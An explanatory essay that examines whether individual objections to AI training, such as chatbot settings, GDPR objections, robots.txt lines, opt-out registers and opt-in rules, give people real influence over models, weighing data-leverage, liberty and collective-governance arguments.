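# Do individual objections give people real influence over how AI systems are trained?

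## Ways to object to AI training, and what would count as influence

An objection mechanism lets a person or website owner refuse to have their data used to train an AI model. People can change a setting in a chatbot account, send a company a legal form, or add lines to a file on their website. Some groups also want a public register where authors could list works they want kept out of training. A single refusal withholds a tiny part of what a model learns from, so any influence has to come from many refusals together.

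### Where the data comes from

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer uses far less material to train it to behave as the developer wants, for instance to answer questions and decline some requests.

Web text reaches developers through crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, runs CCBot and publishes what it collects. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, calls Common Crawl the main source of web data for training AI models. Other AI crawlers build search indexes or fetch a page when a user asks a question, so a site owner may want to refuse one kind of visit and allow another.

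Companies also hold data that outside crawlers cannot fully reach. According to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Meta announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train on adult European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, including old ones. OpenAI holds chat logs, and its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) states that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations with it, unless they opt out.

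### Account settings

For most people, the most readily available way to object to AI training is a setting in an account they already have. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) covers opting out of training in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI. Companies continue to add such settings. On 1 December, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History*, described a new Google setting that controls whether media saved in a person's search history may be used to train the company's generative models.

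OpenAI may train on individuals' data unless they opt out, but it may train on business customers' data only if they opt in. Opting out keeps an individual's new conversations out of training, but OpenAI makes no such promise about older ones. As of March 2026, switching off training in ChatGPT did not change the settings in Sora, OpenAI's video service, though a single request through the company's privacy portal covered both.

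An account setting binds only the company that offers it and covers what the account holder does there. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from an American digital rights group, shows that what a person can refuse therefore varies from product to product.

### The right to object under data protection law

European Union law also gives people a right to object that does not depend on a company choosing to offer a switch. Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data that an organisation uses for a public task or for its "legitimate interests". The legitimate interests basis lets an organisation use personal data without consent, provided that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. A person may object at any time "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The organisation must then stop using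 the data, unless it needs the data for legal claims or demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

Meta relies on legitimate interests for its AI training, so the right to object applies. Its form doesn't require users to give reasons, though the article's wording would allow Meta to ask for them. According to the Hamburg data protection authority, an objection takes effect once Meta confirms it. It covers only future training. Data Meta used before then stays in the model because nobody can yet remove its influence. People with several accounts must object for each one unless the accounts are linked. People without a Meta account have a separate form, which requires more detail and supporting documents. In May 2025, Meta offered no way to object to training on conversations with its chatbot.

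An Article 21 objection binds only the organisation that receives it, so a person whose name appears on pages that five developers have crawled has to write to all five.

The rule may change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position on data protection (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Its new Article 88bis would expressly let companies develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The right to object would stay, but commentators disagree about how much that would matter. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reads the text as applying the right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, which would widen Article 21. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that mentioning the right adds nothing because it would apply anyway, and that the new permission would affect people who were never customers of an AI company. None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen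 expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

### Robots.txt and the reservation of rights

Under copyright law, the right to refuse belongs to whoever holds the rights in a work. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including commercial developers, to copy works they have lawful access to for text and data mining, which means analysing them by machine. This exception does not apply to a work if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", which lawyers call a rights reservation. A reservation does not stop research organisations and cultural heritage institutions from mining the work for scientific research, which Article 3 permits separately.

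The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify reservations and comply with them. The EU's Court of Justice is considering whether Article 4 of the copyright directive covers the training of language models at all, and *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) addressed the question in November.

In practice, a reservation is usually a few lines in robots.txt, a text file that lists what named crawlers may fetch from a website. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, an owner names GPTBot and disallows the whole site. The file is a request and doesn't block anything itself. A network block is firmer because the site's server or delivery network refuses the crawler's requests. Owners can also use TDMRep, a protocol for text and data mining, or a line called a Content Signal, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025 and which can forbid training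 while permitting search. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026 and found that instructions to crawlers and Content Signals were the main mechanism in more than 93% of opt-outs in each country.

Even neighbouring countries under the directive differ on what counts as a valid reservation. German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable. Poland also requires metadata, and Slovak law doesn't require any particular form. Creative Commons complains in *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard and that developers don't respect the tools already in use.

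At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a few lines in robots.txt that refuse training to all crawlers at once, so site owners would not have to keep adding crawlers to a list. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that the proposal has no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but may become the standard in practice once the four companies deploy it, as all have promised to do by 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the company's support as voluntary. The commitment is somewhat firmer in Europe, because signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have agreed to follow machine-readable preferences.

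The effect of these lines will vary by company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google they will also cover grounding, in which the Gemini model draws on retrieved material while answering. Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so owners who rely on those tags will have to switch to keep their opt-out.

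### Opt-out registers

A robots.txt file applies only to the site that hosts it. If a photograph appears on twenty sites, twenty separate files apply to it, and the photographer may control none of them. A register would attach the refusal to the photograph itself, so it would cover copies on any site.

The EU has no such register yet. Creative Commons proposes one, along with a common standard. In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) argue for a system of certified registries, based on 18 months of building and running a public registry of works that are out of copyright. They say that creators cannot reliably communicate opt-outs to the companies that must respect them, and that those companies cannot reliably find them. Copyright in Europe arises without registration, so there is no public record of who owns what. An entry in a future register would bind developers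 only to the extent that the law treated it as a valid reservation of rights.

### Users, site owners, authors and people in the picture

Different people control these mechanisms. Suppose a wedding photographer uses ChatGPT for invoices, shows a portfolio on a personal website, and sells pictures to a magazine. As a user, the photographer can switch off training on the invoices. As a website owner, the photographer can edit the portfolio's robots.txt or leave it to the hosting company, which often writes the file. As an author, the photographer also holds rights in the magazine pictures, but crawlers on the magazine's site read the magazine's robots.txt. Lawenda notes that site owners often don't hold the rights to what they publish. The IETF cautions in its draft vocabulary for AI preferences that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from a server, so a crawler cannot tell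 from the file whether the author agrees.

The bride and groom are in a weaker position than the photographer because they own neither the copyright nor the website. If a guest posts a picture of them publicly on Instagram, the couple's own objections to Meta do not cover it, and whether Meta trains on it depends on whether the guest has objected. The Hamburg authority suggests asking the guest to object or requesting deletion.

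### Three meanings of influence

People who say that objections give influence over AI may mean different things. The most modest meaning is exclusion, where a person's data stays out of the training set. An objection of this kind succeeds if the data is left out, regardless of how the model turns out.

A stronger claim is that objecting can give people bargaining power. Developers need data, and those who can withhold it may be able to extract payment or better terms. Researchers call this data leverage. Such bargaining often ends with the developer paying to train on the data, so a publisher can gain bargaining power but give up keeping its work out of training.

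The strongest claim is that people gain a say in how a model behaves, such as which requests it refuses or how it treats a political dispute. Keeping data out of training is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. A user can withhold every conversation without changing how the chatbot behaves, and a member of a consultation panel might change its rules without withholding any data.

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when they are dissatisfied with an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or speak up to change it, which he called voice. Exit puts pressure on a firm because customers take their money with them, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong. People who use voice give their reasons, though managers may ignore them.

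Objecting to training is a weak form of exit. The person withdraws data but usually goes on using the product, so the developer loses no sale. Meta's users, for example, can object and keep using the chatbot. The withdrawal mostly applies to future training. A line in robots.txt also contains no reason, so a site owner who fears losing readers sends the same signal as one who dislikes a model's politics. Hirschman also worried that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave. Similarly, if people with strong views on privacy withdraw their writing, the model learns from fewer texts that express those views.

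### What has to go right

An objection changes a model in the way the objector hoped only if five conditions hold. The person has to know about the training, find the control and use it. The developer has to honour the signal, which requires software that recognises it as well as good will. The developer must not get the same data elsewhere, from a copy on another site, a friend's account or a licensed collection. Leaving out the data has to change the model, which it may not if plenty of similar material remains. Finally, the change has to be in the direction the objector wanted.

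Because every condition must hold, their shares multiply. The figures below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements, for a million people who each contribute the same amount of data. Each figure applies only to the cases that met the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition | Assumed share or chance | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person knows and objects | 10% | 10% |
| The developer honours the objection | 80% | 8% |
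| The developer does not get the data elsewhere | 50% | 4% |
| The missing data changes the model noticeably | 10% | 0.4% |
| The change goes the way the objector wanted | 50% | 0.2% |

On these numbers, 100,000 people object and 40,000 of them keep their data out, so the model learns from 4% less material. A person picked at random has a 2 in 1,000 chance of meeting all five conditions. Someone who has already objected has a 40% chance of keeping their data out and a 2% chance of changing the model as intended. Keeping data out requires only the conditions in the first three rows. Bargaining power may not require the last two either, since a developer who merely fears a worse model or a lawsuit has a reason to negotiate.

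The fourth figure depends on the three above it, which the simple product does not show. A large gap in the data is more likely to matter than a small one. Suppose uptake, the share of those entitled to object who do so, rises from 10% to 50%, so that the missing data grows from 4% to 20%. If the chance of a noticeable change then rises from 10% to 60%, the final product becomes 6%, thirty times the earlier figure with five times as many objectors. However, having more objectors does not by itself improve the figure in the last row, and a larger gap can also push the model further in a direction they dislike.

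## The case that individual objections give people real influence

People defend individual objections for different reasons. Some expect them to give the public bargaining power over developers. Others value them because each person decides alone, or because training can go ahead while people who object stay out of it. Some think a right to refuse is worth having even if no model changes. These arguments depend on different facts, so evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

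### Leverage from withholding data

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes data leverage as a power that a group uses when it harms a company's technology or helps a competitor's by changing the data it supplies, or threatens to do either.

The argument is that developers need good data, including new data as the world changes, and cannot replace all the data that people withhold through objection mechanisms. A developer who expects these objections to make its product worse therefore has a reason to offer people better terms.

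Vincent and colleagues call withholding or deleting data a "data strike". Deleting old data hurts a company only if it then retrains or discards the models trained on that data. There is some precedent for forcing companies to discard models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. A strike can also target part of a service. For example, users of a film service could withhold their ratings for one genre, so that recommendations in that genre get worse while the rest stay good.

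In more recent writing, Vincent concedes that one person's data matters less than it used to. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, a 2026 post on his newsletter, Data Leverage, gives an invented example. One person's contribution might raise a model's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent in a dataset of ten people, but add only 0.001 points in a dataset of ten million.

Who withdraws also matters. Suppose that each doubling of the data on a subject raises a model's score on that subject by 2 points, and that everyone contributes equally. If a random 1% of contributors withdraw, the score falls by about 0.03 points. If five of the ten specialists who write about a rare subject withdraw, the model loses half its data on that subject, and its score there falls by 2 points.

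In the newsletter post, Vincent reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thinks objections are most likely to have influence when they involve rare material or evaluation data, which developers use to test whether a model's answers are any good. In a narrow field, only a few experts may be able to judge those answers. Vincent expects developers to depend less on the public by buying licences and generating synthetic data, and argues that this gives more leverage to people who can supply whatever remains scarce.

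In the post, Vincent advises people to opt out by default, and to opt in only if they benefit directly or if companies become much more open about how they use the data. People lose almost nothing by opting out, and they keep the option of bargaining later. Vincent also suggests rotating between AI products to keep switching easy. A user who switches can take data away from one company and give it to a rival, which Vincent calls "conscious data contribution".

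Developers' statements support both sides. OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and journalism*, said that any single source, including the New York Times, "is not significant for the model's intended learning". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, similarly said that the "individual work of most creators isn't valuable enough for it to matter", as quoted by the Data Leverage Blog. But Fratta (2024), a Meta privacy policy director defending the company's plans in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, warned that without local data Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience" and could not launch its assistant in Europe.

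These statements can all be true, since data from many people may be valuable even when no one person's data is. OpenAI, which was answering a lawsuit from the New York Times, also had reason to play down the newspaper's contribution, while Meta, which was protesting a regulator's request to delay training, had reason to play up the value of European posts. Later events weakened Meta's warning. According to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), the company launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, the month before it announced that it would soon begin training on Europeans' public posts.

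If people's data is valuable only in aggregate, each person has little reason to object, because the objector makes the effort while any better terms might benefit everyone, including people who did nothing. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that companies have more bargaining power because they obtain data from people one at a time, in billions of exchanges that each seem trivial. They want representatives to negotiate for large groups instead. On this account, an organised group can use individual objections as a tool. Scattered objections with no demand attached achieve much less, because the developer doesn't know what would bring the data back.

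The argument that people gain leverage by withdrawing their data needs evidence that withdrawal on a realistic scale makes models noticeably worse or costs developers money, and that developers cannot cheaply replace the data.

### Each person decides for themselves

The economist Milton Friedman gave a general version of the liberty argument in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). In a market, people can each buy the colour of tie they like. If they voted on a colour, the minority would have to wear the majority's choice.

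Objection mechanisms work like the market in this example. A poet who wants models to know her poems can leave them available, and one who hates the idea can refuse. A majority vote would overrule one of them. Fratta appeals to the same idea when stressing that Meta trains on content people "have chosen to make public" and lets them say if they don't want to take part.

Friedman accepted that the argument fails for things people have to share, such as national defence, because one citizen cannot have a large army while a neighbour has a small one. Whether a developer trains on someone's poems is mostly a separate choice for each poet. The finished model's behaviour is much more like national defence, because the same model answers millions of people. If most speakers of a small dialect object to training on their data, the rest may get a model that handles their dialect poorly, although they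 never chose that. The liberty argument is therefore a good reason to let people exclude their own data, but it doesn't give them a say over how a shared model behaves.

Even for exclusion, the argument assumes that people know they have a choice and that the person choosing is the one whose data is at stake. The first assumption is doubtful for data that companies collect from the open web, because people who have never heard of the training haven't decided whether to allow it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidance for public consultation in July. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) say that scraping "often occurs without data subjects being aware of it". The board also accepts that a company may not have to inform people individually if doing so would be impossible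 or take disproportionate effort.

A yes-or-no choice can also be too crude to express what a person wants. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* criticises the web's older signals for allowing little nuance. Newer signals can separate training from search, but they still don't let an author accept training for a medical model and refuse it for an advertising tool.

### Keeping data available without asking everyone

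Developers mostly defend opt-outs as a practical compromise. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later ran Meta's global affairs, called it "not unreasonable" to let people opt out, but argued that asking everyone for permission in advance "just collides with the physics of the technology itself" (The Decoder, *Nick Clegg says a mandatory AI training opt-in would kill the UK's AI industry*).

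Fratta argues that models need local material to understand regional languages and references, but that some people don't want to supply it. Fratta believes companies best balance this need against those people's wishes by being open about what they use and giving users "prominent controls" to opt out. Between 22 May and 10 June 2024, Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails, each with a link to its objection form. Users could reach the form in three clicks, and Meta designed it for people with a lower reading age. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) lists an easier form and a longer notice period among the improvements Meta made after regulators reviewed its plans.

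In a January 2024 statement, OpenAI argued that US law already permits training on public web pages, and said it offers publishers an opt-out "because it's the right thing to do". *Open AI's vision for a social contract*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary, points out, however, that EU copyright law already requires commercial developers to respect rightholders' reservations.

EU legislators made the same practical bet when they wrote that copyright rule, which leaves it to rightholders to object. The European Commission proposed a similar arrangement for personal data in November 2025. Its draft let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop AI but gave people an "unconditional right to object", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The industry group EAIF (2026) described the draft similarly. The member states' version of October 2026 refers to the existing Article 21,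 which noyb describes as an opt-out "in specific cases". That is worse for people who object, because Article 21 lets a company refuse if it can show compelling grounds.

The practical argument assumes that developers cannot realistically ask first, that people who mind can object without much trouble, and that companies then comply. Clegg's point about asking is strong for the open web, where a crawler's operator cannot find every page's author. But that also means the operator cannot warn them all. Meta could reach its account holders, and it could have asked them to agree in the same messages that told them how to refuse. For these users, the case for an opt-out has to be that many people who don't mind would never bother to say yes.

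Objecting is also harder for authors than for account holders. OpenAI admitted in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that robots.txt and similar signals are "incomplete solutions", because many creators don't control the sites where their work appears and other people repost it. The company promised a tool called Media Manager, which would let creators identify their works and say whether OpenAI could train on them, and aimed to have it ready by 2025. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), quoting a TechCrunch investigation, reports that the tool had not appeared by January 2025. A former employee told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority."

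### Refusing when no model changes

A patient may decline to join a medical study even if their refusal wouldn't change the results. Most people would see some value in that right. It lets the patient stay out of a project they haven't agreed to support.

Vincent and colleagues discuss scholars who take a similar view of technology. One of them, Ruha Benjamin, draws on bioethics to argue for "informed refusal" as part of a more just approach to science. Others treat staying off a digital platform as a political act in itself. On this view, a novelist who keeps a book out of a training set has achieved something even if the model's writing is no different as a result.

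This argument needs the least evidence, because it holds no matter how many others object or whether the model gets worse. The refusal does have to work, though, unless its only value is as a statement. Vincent and colleagues cite a study of people who left the dating app Grindr. Most who deleted the app didn't try to close their account or erase their data, so many believed they had left while their profiles remained. Someone whose AI opt-out failed without their noticing would be in the same position.

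The argument is also narrower than the others. It shows only that people should be able to control the use of their own work, the most modest kind of influence. A critic can accept it and still think that individual objections don't affect how AI systems behave.

### Whether silence means acceptance

If very few people object, a defender of opt-outs can say that the rest are content. The Icelandic government's website, Ísland.is, came close to saying this when it told Facebook and Instagram users that if Meta received no objection, the processing was "deemed approved". Legally, silence was not consent, but Meta did not need consent because it relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis. Whether silence shows that people accept the training is a separate factual question.

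We can't answer the question from the share of users who object alone. Suppose 5% of users object, all of whom mind the training. Three very different populations would produce that figure (the numbers are invented).

| Population | Mind the training | Of those, know they can object | Of those, object | Uptake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly content | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Mostly unaware | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
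| Mostly discouraged | 50% | 100% | 10% | 5% |

In the first population, the opt-out works as its defenders intend. In the other two, nine out of ten people who mind have not opted out. Those who are discouraged may find the form tedious, doubt that the company will comply, or think that one person's data makes no difference.

The three populations would react differently to a change in the procedure. Telling everyone about the right to object would raise uptake from 5% to 25% in the unaware population and have no effect on the other two. An easier form would help the discouraged, if effort is what stops them. Asking people directly what they want would distinguish those who are content from the rest. Meta sent billions of notices, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for low uptake among its users than among people whose pages a crawler has fetched, although many users will have ignored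 the message.

A low objection rate doesn't by itself refute the liberty or practicality argument. It is consistent with both if people knew about the training and didn't mind, but it counts against both if they minded and were unaware or discouraged. It has little bearing on the argument that refusal has its own worth, since a right that few people use can matter a great deal to those few.

Low uptake is most damaging to the leverage argument, because a developer loses little when a few ordinary users withdraw, whether or not the others are happy. A small group could still matter if its data were rare. The threat of objections might also be enough, just as a union can win a good contract without striking if the employer believes it would. But developers would have to believe that many more people would object if provoked. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents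 were interested in changing or stopping their use of a company's technology as a protest, and 30% were already doing so. But that survey predates ChatGPT, and people can easily express interest in a protest without acting on it.

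## The case for asking consent first, or for deciding collectively

Some critics of opt-outs want to keep individual choice but reverse the default, so that developers may use a person's data only after that person agrees. Others think individual choice is the wrong basis for the decision, whatever the default. These positions can conflict, because opt-in would give people firmer control over their own data, and the second group thinks such control achieves little even when it works perfectly.

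### Copies that an opt-out misses

Newton-Rex (2024), a composer who once led the audio team at the AI company Stability AI, makes a detailed case for opt-in in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*. The first problem it raises is that robots.txt doesn't cover copies on other people's sites. Rasin (2025), on a Berkeley law journal's blog, makes the same point about artists whose work ends up on Instagram. Creators could instead attach their refusal to the work as metadata, information stored inside the file, but X strips metadata from images when people upload them, and plain text has nowhere to put it.

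A register of refused works would not fully solve this, because a developer would still have to recognise each work in its data. Newton-Rex argues that matching software misses altered copies, bootleg concert recordings, screenshots of text, and parts of larger works, such as the lyrics in a song. That is a good reason to expect gaps, but it doesn't show how large they would be. Even a register that caught only exact copies would keep out many copies that robots.txt doesn't block.

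An opt-in rule requires developers to leave out a picture when they can't tell who owns it, while an opt-out rule lets them use it. Opt-in only helps if developers ask the right person. If a magazine agrees to training on everything it has published online, a wedding photographer's pictures will be included unless someone checks who holds the rights to each picture.

Newton-Rex also objects that opting out takes a lot of effort. Opting out fully would mean tracking down all the music Newton-Rex has released through MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud, Facebook, X, Spotify, Apple Music and a personal website, as well as any that companies and events have licensed. Few people opt out even when it is easier. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, 10% did. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand,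 95% said AI companies should have to ask first. Newton-Rex concludes that most people don't realise they can refuse. That may be right, but the figures come from different groups, and someone can want developers to ask and still agree to a particular deal.

The newsletter version of *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* accepts opt-outs where staying in does a person no harm, or sometimes where everyone eligible gets a clear chance to refuse. It mentions organ donation, pension contributions and marketing emails. Newton-Rex argues that staying in does harm creators, because the model competes with them. Whether they get a clear chance to refuse depends on the developer, so the argument against opt-outs is weaker for Meta's account holders, whom the company notified, than for authors who never heard from anyone.

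Some of these objections are weaker now. In 2024, Newton-Rex complained that publishers couldn't refuse training without disappearing from AI search, and that nobody could keep up with new crawlers. Content Signals address the first complaint, and the robots.txt lines announced in October 2026 should ease the second, but neither helps with copies on other people's sites.

Timing also favours asking first. *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don't Work*, by the Copyright Alliance, an American rightholders' group, points out that an opt-out comes too late for any model already trained on the work.

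But opt-in has an enforcement problem too. Zeldman (2025), in *Your opt-innie wants to talk to your opt-outtie*, argues that an opt-in default works well for a programme that a platform runs itself, but does not stop outside companies from scraping without asking. Zeldman would keep opt-out settings anyway, because companies that ignore them may lose major lawsuits. *AI and Media Companies Find Rare Agreement on TDM Opt-Outs* (PYMNTS, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the AI and media industries both accepted that enforcing such restrictions on public data was not technically feasible. A law requiring consent would face the same difficulty, but it would make a scraper liable even when the owner had set no opt-out signal.

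### Consent to personal data and to particular uses

For personal data, the Austrian privacy group noyb wants Meta to ask for consent under Article 6(1)(a) of the GDPR instead of relying on legitimate interests. The legitimate interests basis depends partly on what people reasonably expect, and noyb (2025) sees no evidence that users expected Meta to train AI on years of their social media activity. Asking for consent would avoid much of the difficulty with copies, since Meta can ask its account holders directly. But if a wedding guest consented, the guest's photographs of the bride and groom would go into the training data without the couple being asked.

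If no law requires opt-in, a company can also abandon it when it wants more data. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes such a reversal at Anthropic. The company had promised not to train on users' conversations unless users submitted them, for instance as feedback. It then told consumers that it would train on their conversations unless they opted out by 28 September 2025.

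Even authors who freely consent to training make only one decision, which covers everything people later do with the model. In April 2026, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues proposed also checking consent each time someone uses a model, in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*. They work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a large music business, and use music as their example.

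In one design, an AI agent reads a user's request and picks out any named artist or work. A second agent looks these up in a registry, where rightholders have set their conditions. The system produces the output only if the request meets all the conditions, and it treats a missing entry as a refusal. Rightholders can change their conditions, withdraw consent or grant it for a limited time.

Suppose a user asks for "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The registry has no entry for the song. Grimes's entry allows people to use the voice with their own recordings and lyrics, but not with someone else's song. The system therefore refuses and suggests a request that Grimes's conditions would allow.

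This would give rightholders a small say in how a model behaves, which keeping data out of training does not. But it works only for requests that name someone. Hutiri and colleagues accept that they have no way to get consent for a whole genre, as a request for "a sad folk song" would require. They also concede that the registry needs the industry's support, that users may find ways around the checks, and that well-known artists may benefit most. A check at the moment of use also doesn't remove anything the model has already learned, so an author who wants to stay out of the model altogether still needs a say before training.

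### Why one person's choice may not be enough

These proposals all leave the decision to individuals or whoever holds the rights. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, doubts that individuals can manage such decisions. Too many organisations hold data for anyone to deal with each one. Harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed harmless when people gave them away. People also decide one transaction at a time, although the harms add up across all of them. Solove still considers individual rights necessary, but thinks lawmakers expect too much of those rights.

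Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI*, go further and call individual control "a dead end". They consider express consent far better than an opt-out, but say both depend on people making good decisions about their data. Their main argument about AI is that companies use patterns in other people's data to make decisions about a person, so controlling one's own data doesn't help. They also say that people who get control over their data will "give it right back". They rely heavily on Kafka's fiction to support that claim, and fiction is weak evidence about how people behave. Solove gives a more convincing explanation in his writing on the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. He argues that managing one's privacy is an endless task, so it can be rational to do it badly. This is another reason not to treat low uptake as acceptance.

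Even if people had unlimited time and patience, a company could still use what a few of them disclose about themselves to infer the same thing about others who resemble them. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call this problem the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. For example, the American retailer Target identified what was distinctive about the shopping of customers who had used its baby shower registry, then looked for similar purchases among its other customers to work out who was likely to be pregnant.

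An invented example shows how little a refusal protects. Suppose 100,000 customers refuse to tell the shop whether they are pregnant, and 2,000 of them are. Another 1,000 pregnant customers join the registry, and the shop finds that 60% of them buy a certain mix of goods. Its other records show that only 1% of customers who aren't pregnant buy the same mix. If the people who refused shop like everyone else, their purchases look like this:

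| Customers who refused to say | Number | Buy the mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnant | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Not pregnant | 98,000 | 980 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,180 |

Of the 2,180 people who buy the mix, 1,200 are pregnant, so the shop can estimate a 55% chance that any one buyer is pregnant. Without the registry data, it would have had to guess 2%.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 registry members withdraw before the shop analyzes the data. With 100 people left, the margin of error on the 60% figure grows from about 3 percentage points to about 10. The shop's estimate for a customer who buys the mix then falls between about 51% and 59%, so the shop can still make nearly the same guess about everyone else.

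The example depends on the registry members resembling those who refused. If only first-time mothers joined, the shop might misjudge the rest. Even so, a fairly small sample can be enough. In *You are who you know*, Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues combined users' profiles with their friendships on two social networks, and could infer some attributes with high accuracy from information on as few as 20% of users.

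Language models raise the same problem. Mireshghallah and Li list a model's ability to infer someone's age or location from innocuous text as a privacy risk. A model can learn to do this from other people's writing, so opt-in wouldn't prevent it either. If only 7% of Meta's EU users agreed to training, the share who wanted it in noyb's German survey, Meta could still learn from about 19 million people.

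A refusal can still do more than keep a person's own posts out of training if their data is hard to replace with other people's. For example, a convincing copy of an actor's voice usually needs recordings of that actor, so a refusal can protect a voice much better than it can protect a fact the actor shares with thousands of others.

Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that technology companies mostly want data for what it reveals about groups, so one person's data affects others who share the relevant trait. Viljoen calls this connection between people a horizontal data relation. Suppose 10,000 speakers of a regional dialect let a company train on their recordings. A speaker who refused may end up with a phone that can now recognize her speech, or with a landlord who uses the same technology to screen out people from her region. Her refusal has little effect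 on either outcome.

In *Democratic Data*, a draft of the same article, Viljoen argues that proposals for individual control and proposals to pay people for their data share this flaw. If the company paid each speaker $20, the woman who refused would still have no say over the landlord's tool. Viljoen objects partly because such data collection can create or worsen unjust relations between people, which a private bargain with one of them doesn't repair. LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* concludes that data needs to be governed at the scale of whole populations, ideally democratically.

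### Whether collective decisions follow

Put briefly, the argument for deciding collectively has four steps.

1. What a model does to a person depends mostly on other people's data.
2. So people who control only their own data cannot control what the model does to them.
3. People should have some control over systems that affect them.
4. So they have to exercise that control together.

The first step is plausible for a model's general behaviour but less so for a cloned voice. The second follows if we accept the first. The fourth needs more support, because a rule can protect people who had no part in making it.

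Solove and Hartzog want the law to treat companies that hold people's data as fiduciaries, which, like trustees, may not act against the interests of those who trust them. They also welcome the EU's AI Act because it restricts or bans some uses of AI without relying on individuals to object. Barocas and Nissenbaum point to medical research, where reviewers judge whether a study is ethical before any patient is asked to consent, and patients can still refuse. Neither approach requires the public to decide what goes into a training set.

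A defender of collective decisions could reply that somebody has to write those duties and choose the reviewers, and that in a democracy the authority to do so comes from the public. That's true, but ordinary legislation would provide that authority. The stronger claim is that members of the public should themselves decide what models learn or how they behave. This would work only if the people deciding understood the question and represented those affected, and if developers acted on the result. Trials of public deliberation offer some evidence on all three conditions.

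Individual control shouldn't be abolished just because it has failed as the main protection. Susser's *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019) argues that if the problem with consent is that it gives people too little agency over their data, we shouldn't discard even flawed ways of strengthening that agency. Susser is defending privacy notices rather than consent itself, but the same reasoning supports keeping a right to object while adding stronger protections.

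### What each alternative would cost

Clegg warned that compulsory opt-in would kill Britain's AI industry. Small developers would probably suffer most. A large platform can ask its own users for permission in an app, while a start-up without users has to find authors or buy licences. Unless the law made them start again, established developers would also keep the models they had already trained and could use them to generate synthetic training data. Newton-Rex complains that no opt-out scheme has ever made developers delete such data. An opt-in rule that applied only to future training could therefore protect today's leading companies from new competitors.

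Opt-in might also harm speakers of small languages. Suppose 7% of speakers agree to training in every language. A language with 50 million people online keeps 3.5 million contributors, and one with 300,000 keeps 21,000. If each doubling of the data adds 2 points to a model's score, as in the earlier example, both languages lose about 8 points. But the smaller one probably started with a lower score, so its model is more likely to end up too poor to use. Lerman (2013) argued more generally in *Big Data and Its Exclusions* that being left out of data can also have consequences for people. Opt-in would at least let speakers weigh that risk for themselves, although those who agreed would still get a worse model because of other people's refusals.

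Tighter control of web data can affect people who have nothing to do with AI training. Open Future's *AI and Creative Labor* warns that blanket robots.txt restrictions also affect search and web archiving. It predicts less harm to European researchers, because rightholders can't use contracts or technical measures to override the researchers' copyright exception.

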